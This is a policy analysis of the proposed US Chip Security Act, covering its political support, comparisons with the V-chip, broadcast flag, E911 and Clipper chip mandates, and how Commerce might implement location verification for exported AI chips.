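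Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* that the subpoena takes effect only if Lutnick doesn't attend. CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026) gave the hearing date as December 17, and Lutnick publicly promised to attend. Still, a Republican committee was willing to threaten a Republican cabinet member over chips. If that willingness lasts, it could help later, because hearings are one of the few ways to make Commerce meet a deadline for chip security rules.

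### Events that could reduce support

A serious flaw in a tracking system would reduce support the most. If hackers broke into the servers behind Fleet Intelligence and published the locations of 100,000 chips, foreign customers would be angry, and Nvidia's earlier warnings about added vulnerabilities would seem much more credible. If this happened before Congress voted, negotiators might drop the chip security provision or replace it with a study. If it happened after enactment, Commerce could switch to audits without going back to Congress, so the law would probably survive but rely less on technology.

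A mistaken shutdown would have a similar effect, even though the Chip Security Act doesn't call for remote shut-off. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. If a bad firmware update caused a comparable outage at AI data centers, few people would distinguish a location check from a kill switch. Ordinary false alarms are more likely but less dramatic. If a network fault made a hospital in Malaysia wait months for a server, for example, the SIA would have a good case to cite.

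A deal with China could reduce or increase support for a mandate. Trump might offer to oppose the chip provisions in return for rare-earth magnets or another concession, and Republicans might go along. But Democrats used Xi's September visit to demand votes on the same bills, and the Chip Security Act was still in the Senate package afterwards. The approval of H200 sales in December 2025 also prompted a new bill to restrict them. A deal is therefore most dangerous to a mandate if it comes just before a vote and includes a specific promise about chip tracking. Dropping the Chip Security Act would also be a less valuable concession to Beijing than dropping the Overwatch Act, because the Chip Security Act doesn't ban any sales to China.

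A fall in the stock market might also make lawmakers who worry about pensions and investment more reluctant to add to Nvidia's costs. Concern about AI shares helped Huang get his job back within two weeks. However, the June text would cost the company little compared with a ban on sales.

### Would an AI accident increase demand for chip controls?

An AI accident's effect on support for chip mandates would depend on whether people thought better control of chips could have prevented it. If an American model caused a disaster while running in a Virginia data center, its chips would be where they were supposed to be, so Congress would be more likely to consider rules on testing, release and liability. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so its supporters would have trouble presenting it as the answer.

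An attack by a Chinese model trained on smuggled chips would be much better evidence for location verification, and so would an accident in which someone ran a dangerous model on chips that nobody could find. The accident would also create demand for stronger features, because being able to stop the chips would matter more than knowing where they were.

Something close to the first of these has already happened on a small scale. In August 2026 The New York Times reported that Russia had tested drones in Ukraine that used an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer to choose when to strike, with no person confirming the target. The drones killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July. According to Talking Points Memo's summary of the report, Nvidia replied that it had not sold the Jetson line in Russia but that resellers offered it. The case involved American chips, a forbidden user and deaths, yet it had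 no obvious effect on the Chip Security Act, which the Senate had already put in its package.

The Jetson is a small computer for robots and drones, and the June text covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers. Advocates can still use such a case to argue for tighter export controls in general, but it doesn't show that tracking data center chips would have saved anyone. Under Kingdon's theory, this may not matter much in practice, because advocates attach existing proposals to whatever problem gets attention. The Chip Security Act would be ready in an emergency, while a detailed law on AI testing might not be.

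Advocates also connect AI dangers to chips through competition with China. On December 2 the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because AI had put existing systems at risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to McGuire's comments presented the warning as a sign of what was at stake in Huang's testimony the next day. With that reasoning, advocates could use many kinds of AI incident to build support for export controls, whichever country's model was involved. But people who blamed an American developer for an incident would probably ask for rules on that developer first.

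## What happened when the United States mandated built-in features before?

Passing the Chip Security Act would not guarantee that anyone checked where AI chips were. The US government has tried before to put features into commercial electronics for a public purpose, with very uneven results. Manufacturers put the V-chip, a parental control, in nearly every new television, but few parents used it. A court struck down the broadcast flag, a copy-protection rule, before it took effect. Mobile phones began sending emergency callers' locations to dispatchers years later than planned. The Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to decrypt phone calls, found few buyers. Four cases can't establish a general rule about mandates, but each resembles a location requirement for AI chips in some way.

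### The V-chip

In the mid-1990s, members of Congress and President Clinton wanted to help parents keep violent and sexual programs from their children. The V-chip reads a rating in the television signal and blocks the programs a parent has chosen to exclude. The Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) reports that many television executives opposed it because they expected to lose viewers and advertising, and that they questioned whether it violated the First Amendment. They still agreed, under political pressure, to create the ratings.

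The Telecommunications Act of 1996 explicitly ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require the V-chip in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more, as reproduced in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*. The Act also banned shipping sets that broke the FCC's rules. Industry would write the technical standard under the FCC's supervision, and broadcasters had a year to produce acceptable ratings before the FCC could step in. The V-chip requirement could not take effect for at least two years.

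Television manufacturers said they could not meet the dates the FCC first proposed for the V-chip, which would have required it in half of all models by July 1998 and the rest a year later. A new television took 18 to 24 months to design, and they didn't want to start before the rules were final. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) moved the dates to July 1999 and January 2000. The commission also refused to make televisions accept rival rating systems, partly because manufacturers warned that this would raise costs and confuse parents.

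Installation of the V-chip went smoothly. Manufacturers told the FCC that it would add less than a dollar to the cost of a set. But families keep televisions for years, and in 2007 the FCC reported that only about 119 million of the 280 million sets in American homes had a V-chip.

Use was much lower. In 2001, 40 percent of parents owned a television with a V-chip, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001). Of those owners, 53 percent did not know they had one, and only 36 percent of those who knew had programmed it. Multiplying the shares gives

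0.40 × 0.47 × 0.36 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent of all parents. By 2004 the share who had ever used it had risen to 15 percent.

Ignorance wasn't the only obstacle to using the V-chip. For *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, Jordan and Woodard (2003) gave V-chip televisions to 110 families in the Philadelphia area without telling them the study's purpose. A year later, nine families had the V-chip switched on, 24 had tried it and given up, and 77 had never tried it. Training helped somewhat. Of the families whose mothers learned how to program the device, 36 percent tried it, compared with 23 percent of the others. Programming it required going through at least five menus, and several families missed the final step of setting a password, so their sets blocked nothing.

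Jordan and Woodard then programmed the V-chip for 28 families, who agreed to leave it on for a month. Most mothers liked it, which suggests that the difficult setup had put off people who would otherwise have used it. But the children mostly kept watching their usual programs. The average family also had four televisions, so a child could look for one without a V-chip.

The FCC concluded in 2007 that the V-chip was "of limited effectiveness" in protecting children from violent programs. That is a little harsh on the law, because Congress meant to give parents a choice, and about a third of the families who never tried the V-chip said they didn't need it. But it is fair criticism of how parents were told about that choice. Victoria Rideout, who ran Kaiser's research on children and media, told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that nobody had organized an effort to inform them because "no one stands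 to profit from it". In April 2026 the FCC (2026) was still asking whether the public knew what the V-chip could do.

The V-chip also depended on accurate ratings, and networks rated their own programs. The FCC cited an economist's finding that programs with stricter ratings earned less from advertising, which gave the networks a reason to be lenient.

### The broadcast flag

Film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would copy digital television programs and share them over the internet. They asked the FCC to require receivers to respond to a "flag", a code in the broadcast signal that would stop a device from redistributing the program. They argued that without this protection, the most valuable programs would move from free television to pay channels.

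Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to object to the broadcast flag. Many worried about privacy and losing control of their recordings, and other critics said the flag would slow innovation without stopping copying. Electronics companies disagreed among themselves. Philips objected to the studios' preferred protection technology, which came from five competitors and would have blocked all internet distribution of flagged programs. The FCC responded by creating an interim process to review different technologies, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves Broadcast Flag*. TV Technology's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* reports that the Consumer Electronics Association welcomed the compliance date it had requested.

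The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) required receivers made from July 1, 2005 to include a content-protection feature. No statute mentioned the feature, so the commission relied on "ancillary" authority, a power it inferred from its general responsibility for communication by wire and radio. It admitted that it might never have used this power over manufacturers in this way before. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the rule but doubted that the FCC could issue it without Congress, and hoped a court would decide the question before the deadline.

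Nine library and consumer groups sued. One of their witnesses, a university librarian in North Carolina, helped a professor put short television clips online for students learning Spanish. In May 2005, less than two months before the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled for the groups in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. The judges held that the FCC could regulate a television while it was receiving a broadcast, but that the flag affected only what happened afterwards. They didn't decide whether the flag was good policy or conflicted with copyright law.

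The court contrasted the flag with a 1962 law that let the FCC require televisions to receive every broadcast channel. Congress had considered giving the FCC a broader power to set "minimum performance standards" for televisions, but dropped it and required only that sets receive all the channels "adequately". When the FCC later tried to require more of manufacturers than existing technology could do, a court threw out that standard too.

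The requirement never took effect, and the FCC (2011) eventually deleted it from its rules. Whether it would have reduced copying is therefore unknown.

### Emergency location for mobile phones

Dispatchers can usually look up the address of a 911 caller on a landline, but they couldn't do this for callers on early mobile phones. Public safety organizations wanted the location of every mobile caller, and in 1996 they reached what a statement published by the FCC (2001) called a "hard-fought consensus" with the wireless industry. The FCC then ordered mobile carriers to provide Enhanced 911 (E911). Carriers need FCC licenses to use the airwaves, so the commission had much firmer authority over them than it later claimed over television makers.

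Phase I of the order required carriers to send the caller's number and the location of the cell tower handling the call. Phase II required them to locate the caller to within 125 meters on about 67 percent of calls by October 1, 2001.

At first, everyone expected the network to locate the phone, for example by comparing when its signal reached several towers. Within a few years, companies could put satellite positioning in the phone, and the FCC (1999) changed its rules so that the two methods could compete. Carriers had to locate 67 percent of calls to within 100 meters if they used the network, or to within 50 meters if they used the handset. The standards differed because a handset system was more accurate but reached customers only as they bought new phones, while a network system could locate phones that people already owned.

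Carriers largely missed the Phase I deadline, and many then asked for waivers from Phase II, RCR Wireless reported. In 2000 the FCC kept the October 2001 date but gave carriers seven more months to start distributing phones that could report their location. When October came, it granted waivers to large carriers and referred some cases to its enforcement staff. That same week, Sprint sold its first compliant phone, which was more than twice as accurate as the FCC had thought possible in its 1996 order.

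Carriers that chose the handset method now had to get location-capable phones to 95 percent of their subscribers by the end of 2005. Many small carriers asked for more time, and the FCC weighed their financial and technical problems against the need for speed. Some delays came from local emergency call centers. Carriers had to send precise locations only after a center asked for them, and many centers needed new equipment to use the information.

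The FCC kept changing the accuracy rules after the phones had spread. A carrier that averaged its results over a large area could hide poor performance in part of it, so in 2010 the commission required carriers to meet the standard within each county or call center's territory. Ford reports in *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service* that the commission later decided to phase out the looser standard for network methods. Calls from inside buildings remained difficult to locate, and in 2015 the commission added separate rules for them.

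E911 is the clearest success of the four cases. Ordinary phones now report an emergency caller's location, as the FCC's order intended. The order was only part of the reason, since phone makers also had a commercial incentive to add satellite positioning for maps and other services.

### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls, in April 1993. Two government agencies would each hold part of each chip's key, and police with legal authorization could combine the parts to listen in. The National Security Agency designed the encryption method and kept it secret.

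The government never required private companies to use the Clipper chip. It adopted a voluntary standard and bought some of the devices to try to create a market. Civil liberties groups distrusted the plan, and technology companies warned that foreign customers would not buy products whose encryption keys the U.S. government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls. Few people bought the devices, and by 1996 the administration had largely abandoned the chip.

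Nvidia has cited the Clipper chip as a warning against kill switches. The comparison fits location checks less well, because they don't expose the owner's data. But Clipper did show that a government feature can repel buyers even when it comes with something they want, in this case strong encryption.

### Comparing the four cases

| | V-chip | Broadcast flag | E911 location | Clipper chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
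| Legal authority | Explicit statute | Implied power, which a court rejected | FCC power over licensed carriers | No mandate; voluntary standard and government purchases |
| Benefit to the owner | Useful to parents who wanted it | None; it limited what owners could do | Large in an emergency | Encryption, but with government access |
| Cost | Under $1 per television | Disputed | New phones or network equipment, plus call center upgrades | Over $1,000 for AT&T's telephone device |
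| Trust | Parents controlled it | Viewers feared for privacy and use | Callers wanted dispatchers to find them | Very low |
| Choice of method | One industry standard | Several technologies, subject to FCC approval | Network, handset or both | One secret design |
| Result | In nearly all new sets, but 15 percent of parents had used it by 2004 | Never took effect | Widespread after years of delay | Abandoned |

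The V-chip and the broadcast flag are the most useful comparison for judging how much legal authority matters, because the FCC tried to put both in televisions. Congress had passed a statute specifically for the V-chip but not for the flag. The two features also differed in other ways, and owners had more reason to sue over the flag because it restricted them. Still, the court struck down the flag only because the FCC lacked the authority to require it.

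The benefit to phone owners helps explain why E911 met little public resistance. The V-chip also benefited owners and cost little, but that wasn't enough to get parents to use it. Both features were successfully installed, though the V-chip relied on one standard and E911 allowed several methods. This difference makes sense because every television had to read the same ratings signal, while dispatchers needed only a caller's position, however the carrier found it.

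### What carries over to AI chips

The Commerce Department is more like the dispatcher, because it needs trustworthy evidence and can get it in more than one way. E911 therefore supports leaving the method open, as the Chip Security Act does. If the FCC had insisted on the network methods it expected in 1996, it would have excluded the method that proved more accurate.

But E911 combined this freedom with a numerical test, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act has no comparable test. Commerce would have to write one, and it should avoid the averaging problem that the FCC corrected in 2010. If a cloud company had 95,000 chips in Ireland and 5,000 in Malaysia, and lost 2,000 of the Malaysian ones, it could still report that it had verified 98 percent of its chips, even though the figure for Malaysia would be only 60 percent.

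The V-chip's history suggests that a mandated feature can be installed and still go unused. A location check could run automatically, without anyone having to find it in a menu, but someone would still have to act on the results. If BIS received thousands of alerts and investigated almost none, the check would be about as useful as an unprogrammed V-chip. However, BIS has a duty to catch smugglers, and nobody had a comparable reason to promote the V-chip.

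Company attestations could also have the same weakness as television ratings. The networks rated their own programs and had reason to be lenient, and a data center owner may have as much reason to overlook missing chips.

Delays seem likely, but they would not necessarily make a mandate fail. Almost four years passed between the V-chip law and the date when all new sets of the required size had to comply. The deadline for carriers using the handset method to reach 95 percent of their subscribers was nine years after the first E911 order. Location software could spread faster, because Nvidia can send it to some existing chips instead of waiting for customers to replace them. If Commerce grants extensions, it would be safer to set new dates and penalize some violators, as happened with E911, than to issue an open-ended waiver.

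The broadcast flag precedent is less of a threat to a chip mandate, because BIS has much more explicit power to impose conditions on exports than the FCC had over televisions. A new statute would matter mainly because it would require Commerce to act, but its wording could also limit the department, as the word "adequately" limited the FCC. For example, the June text's feasibility limit would prevent Commerce from using the first requirement to force companies to invent better techniques.

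### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between E911 and a location check on AI chips is that smugglers will try to defeat the check. Emergency callers want dispatchers to find them, so the FCC could judge E911 mainly by its accuracy in ordinary use, which makes its success weaker evidence than it first appears. The broadcast flag and the Clipper chip had to withstand people who wanted to get around them, but the flag never took effect, and Blaze found a way around Clipper within about a year.

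A few companies design nearly all the chips that the act would cover, and Nvidia alone supplies most of the market. This concentration should make installation easier than it was for televisions, but it also gives Nvidia more influence over the standard than any one television maker had.

Cost per unit should be a smaller obstacle for AI chips than it was for televisions. A dollar is about 0.3 percent of the price of a $300 television. The same share of a $30,000 chip would be $100, which could pay for a lot of software and some inspection. This comparison leaves out the cost of delayed sales, which was barely an issue with the V-chip because the feature didn't affect who could buy a television.

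The buyers are different too. Data center engineers can work through five menus and already monitor their machines, but they are also better able than most parents to notice what a feature does, bargain over it or disable it. A location check benefits an honest operator less than E911 benefits an emergency caller, unless the check also helps recover stolen chips or speeds up export licenses.

The V-chip, the broadcast flag and E911 all applied to products or services for Americans. People who disliked them could complain to Congress or sue, as the librarians did, and a company that refused to comply risked losing the American market. The Chip Security Act would apply to exports. A data center operator in Malaysia has no vote in the United States and may not trust American courts, but it can look for another supplier. Clipper is the closest precedent for that problem, but an imperfect one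 because its customers could easily buy other encryption products. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives, and while that lasts they may accept a feature they distrust.

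## Would support extend to stronger features, and could a mandate last?

Most supporters of the Chip Security Act want to stop smugglers, and few have endorsed features that would do more than that. They would probably accept measures that make a location check harder to cheat. Remote shut-off and limits on AI training would have much less support, especially if they applied to American users. A location mandate could remain law for years and achieve little, because the Commerce Department would choose the method and Congress would decide each year how much to spend on enforcement.

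### Who would back each feature

The last column of the table contains inferences from each group's interests and its positions on related questions.

| Feature | On record in favor | On record against | Likely positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper reporting | CNAS; the June 2026 text has Commerce study ways to prevent tampering | Nobody prominent | Most supporters of location checks would accept it, and Nvidia's newer chips already do some of it |
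| Usage reporting | CNAS, in its January 2024 report | ITI, which objected to "workload verification" | Cloud companies would resist; security conservatives might accept it for foreign data centers only |
| Limits on large training runs | Rehman, who wants a treaty to pause AI development | Nobody in the chip security debate, where the idea has hardly come up | AI safety groups would split; American developers and the White House would oppose it |
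| License-dependent operation | Foster; CNAS in January 2024 | Nvidia, if an outsider could disable a chip | Foreign buyers would oppose it; Republicans would divide |
| Remote shut-off | No member of Congress appears to be proposing it | Nvidia; CNAS said in December 2024 that it did not advocate an at-will version | Nearly all companies and foreign governments would oppose it |

Tim Scott has come closest among senior Republicans to asking for more, with the December 7 tracking proposal that EconoTimes reported. He wanted Commerce to learn which companies use a chip, which would require a record of each data center's customers or a feature that reported on use. Scott may not have had either in mind, but his remark suggests that some usage reporting could win Republican votes if it focused on Chinese companies renting chips abroad.

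Lawmakers could also get that information without changing the chips. CSIS opposes rushing into chip-level mandates but thinks cloud companies should have to verify and monitor high-risk AI work, much as banks must verify their customers. Such a requirement would divide the supporters of usage reporting. Those who mainly want to catch Chinese tenants could settle for it, leaving mostly AI safety groups to argue for meters in the chips.

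### Why smuggling unites people who disagree about AI

At the December 3 hearing, Elizabeth Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". But whatever people thought of AI regulation, she said, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Scott, who spoke just before her, had presented the hearing as an example of "bipartisanship in a broken political environment", according to Hendrix.

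The two senators can agree because an anti-smuggling rule would mostly burden smugglers, foreign data centers and a few chip companies. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. A limit on training runs, by contrast, would restrict American AI developers, which have lobbyists and employees in many states. Republicans who support chip tracking to keep the United States ahead of China would see such a limit as slowing the United States down.

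An international agreement would divide the coalition even more. China would be unlikely to accept limits on its AI training unless someone could also check American data centers. Rehman wants Commerce to keep a compulsory record of exported chips partly because it could help verify such a treaty. But the record would omit Huawei's chips and any chips that stay in the United States, where much of the world's AI computing takes place. Covering the chips in the United States would require a new law, and many of the Chip Security Act's supporters would probably vote against that law.

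AI safety groups therefore have a reason to keep their larger aims out of this debate. If they presented location checks as the first step toward a treaty, they could lose the support of security conservatives. But their opponents can still make that connection, because CNAS's 2024 report discussed enforcing international agreements.

### The planned study: a first step or a place to wait?

The June text requires Commerce to study further mechanisms within two years of enactment and again in each of the following three years. These studies will be the best early test of whether a location mandate leads to anything stronger.

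The study could cover much more than tamper protection. Under the U.S. House of Representatives amendment, Commerce may examine any method for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of covered chips, which would include usage reporting and operating licenses. Commerce would also have to estimate what it would cost someone to defeat each method on a large scale. If a credible estimate put the cost of beating a timing check at $50 a chip, for example, the case for stronger protection would be easy to make, because smugglers would simply pay.

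Commerce could find many reasons to wait in the same study. It must consider effects on performance, new security weaknesses and industry feedback, and it can conclude that no improvement is needed. Each annual assessment also seems to give the department another two years to act. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the last assessment would be due in late 2031 and the last deadline for action would be in late 2033. Features that need new hardware would take longer still, since CSIS estimates that major design and manufacturing changes take two to three years.

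On that schedule, the first study would be due in December 2028, after the next presidential election and a few weeks before the inauguration. This timing adds another difficulty, because outgoing officials would write the study and their successors would decide whether to use it.

The study is most likely to produce better tamper protection, because that serves the purpose supporters already agree on, and it will probably postpone the rest. BIS's 2023 request for ways to limit chip clusters is a discouraging precedent, since it seems to have led to no rule. In a serious effort, Commerce would pay skilled attackers to test particular designs, publish at least some of the results and name the mechanisms it was considering. A report that mostly called for more research would be a sign of postponement.

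### From enactment to a working rule

If the bill becomes law this December, Commerce's first report will be due in July 2027. The report will probably matter more than the final rule that December, because the rule has to follow the report's recommendations. A company that wants audits instead of timing checks will therefore have to persuade Commerce in the first seven months.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may not be eager to choose the stricter option. The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* described an Axios report that Lutnick was the only cabinet official to resist Trump's attempts to crack down on shipping restricted chips to Chinese AI companies through other countries. But he reportedly advised Trump in 2025 against selling Blackwell chips to China. He also might not have the final say, since other parts of the government directed the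 writing of the November rule on remote access.

Public consultation would favor whoever has data. Nvidia can report how often the chips it monitors fail to respond for innocent reasons. Independent researchers can criticize its figures, but they would struggle to produce their own without access to a comparable number of chips.

A technical standard could strengthen the rule or delay it. Like the trade groups, CSIS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead a review before any mandate, and CSIS also wanted allies involved. If NIST ran the review while Commerce wrote the rule, the result might be harder for one company to control. If Commerce waited for NIST to finish, it could easily miss the December deadline.

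The June text provides no money for this work. BIS would have to take staff from other duties or persuade Congress to increase its budget. Congress could also use an annual spending bill to bar BIS from enforcing the rule, which would suspend the statute's effect without changing its text.

Courts would probably play a small part, because the exemptions that protect a weak rule from advocacy groups would also protect a strict one from chipmakers. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute, for instance by using the first requirement to demand a technique that wasn't feasible when the statute was enacted. The argument that an agency had exceeded its authority defeated the broadcast flag, but judges would probably accept it here only in a clear case.

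A waiver is a more serious threat to a strict rule. Commerce would have to justify a waiver to Congress, but the June text sets no end date for it. Commerce would also have to assess foreign competitors every year, giving chipmakers a regular chance to argue for a waiver. Congress could reverse one only by passing a new law, which the president could veto.

Congress would have more influence through its investigations. The June text extends the export act's confidentiality rules to chip security. Those rules normally keep company data from the public, but the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee could request it, so lawmakers could keep checking on Commerce even after losing their majority. EconoTimes reported that Scott called on December 7 for testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and for a review of Nvidia's correspondence with Commerce. Questions like these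 would be more useful in August 2027, just after the first report, than after the final rule.

A new president could issue another rule in January 2029 to change the method, making the checks stricter or weaker, since the statute would permit both. The Congressional Review Act also lets a new Congress, with the president's approval, use simple majority votes to cancel regulations issued late in the previous Congress. A chip rule finished on time in December 2027 should be safe from cancellation in 2029, but one delayed past the summer of 2028 might not be.

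### One statute, two outcomes

The June text could produce two very different systems. Suppose first that Commerce's July 2027 report recommends audits and company attestations, on the grounds that timing checks need more testing, and that the final rule leaves out the optional duty to report chips that owners can't account for. Each year, American cloud companies would sign a statement based on inventories they already keep. Foreign data centers would hire auditors, who would arrange their visits in advance. BIS would collect the paperwork but have too few people to check much of it.

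In 2029 a newspaper finds that a Thai company sold 3,000 chips to a buyer in China and passed its last audit with borrowed servers. The company loses its access to American chips, and Commerce promises better audits. Nobody knows whether the case is typical, because the system doesn't count missing chips. A system like this could last a long time, because no chip has changed, few companies have reason to complain, and the administration can truthfully say that it met the deadline.

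Suppose the report recommends timing checks for every exported chip, with surprise inspections for data centers that stay offline. Commerce sets a maximum reply time, hires outsiders to attack the system, and puts an independent organization in charge of the servers. The seller registers each chip's key and destination before the chip leaves the United States. In the first year, network faults make thousands of chips look suspicious, some honest customers wait months for their next shipment, and Nvidia asks for a waiver.

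If Commerce gets through that year, it will have information it could never get from the paperwork. When the Thai company's 3,000 chips stop responding, an investigator calls within weeks. By 2029 BIS can compare how often chips go missing in each country and among each reseller's customers, and use the results to ease some licenses and refuse others. Companies that have paid for the system also have a reason to insist that their competitors pay too. But this outcome is more vulnerable to sudden failure, because a leak of chip locations could end it in a week, while a leaked audit would get little press coverage.

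Neither system would cover chips already installed abroad unless someone later moved or resold them, because the requirement applies to exports and transfers.

The first method chosen would also affect how easily stronger features could be added later. Once every exported chip had a registered key and answered a trusted server, a software update might be enough to add signed reports of how much computing each chip did. With audits alone, supporters of usage reporting would have to start from scratch. Opponents of stronger features therefore have good reason to fight over which method comes first, even if a location check does them little harm.

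A mixture of the two systems is more likely than either extreme. Under the current administration, the mixture would probably lean toward paperwork, with timing checks for the riskiest resellers.

### Coalitions that could change the outcome

Nvidia could decide to accept a mandate that its own software, Fleet Intelligence, would satisfy. It has already moved somewhat toward that position. On November 30 it said it had confidence in Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and Huang promised in written testimony to share information with the government. Neither statement endorsed a tracking law, so a formal comment asking Commerce to accept Fleet Intelligence would be better evidence, as would a change in the Semiconductor Industry Association's position. If AMD then objected that the standard favored its rival, that would suggest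 Nvidia had accepted a mandate on those terms. Supporters would gain a powerful ally, but they would need to keep Nvidia from running the servers and judging the results itself.

Cloud companies, by contrast, want permission to ship chips to their foreign data centers without waiting for licenses. Microsoft and Amazon could offer public support if Commerce's first report recommended looser controls on chips with security mechanisms. The clearest sign would be a BIS license exemption that depended on verified locations, followed by an endorsement from one of the companies in its own name. An exemption based only on paperwork would give the companies what they want without helping technical verification.

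An agreement among allies would take longer. CSIS recommends that the United States work with them to align standards for voluntary verification. General promises of cooperation, like the European Union's in August 2025, mean little. It would mean more if the EU, Japan or Singapore published rules accepting the same technical evidence as Commerce, or if several governments agreed to run the timing servers together.

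The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will probably press Commerce harder than the current one has. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return* reports that several lawmakers said Huang's reinstatement made tighter controls on chip exports to China more urgent, and that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said the administration's role in it showed that Congress must act. Foster plans to introduce his operating-license bill in the new year. A Republican cosponsor for that bill, particularly one who worked on the Chip Security Act, would be the first real evidence that support extends beyond location checks. More money for BIS and a hearing soon after Commerce's July report would show that Congress is serious about the mandate it already has.

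The greater risk in the new Congress is that Democrats put chip tracking into a broad bill to regulate American AI developers, combining two subjects that Warren kept apart on December 3. Republicans who support tracking as a measure against China could then vote no without seeming to protect smugglers. Warren could avoid that by moving the bills separately, and her choice should be clear once the first drafts appear.
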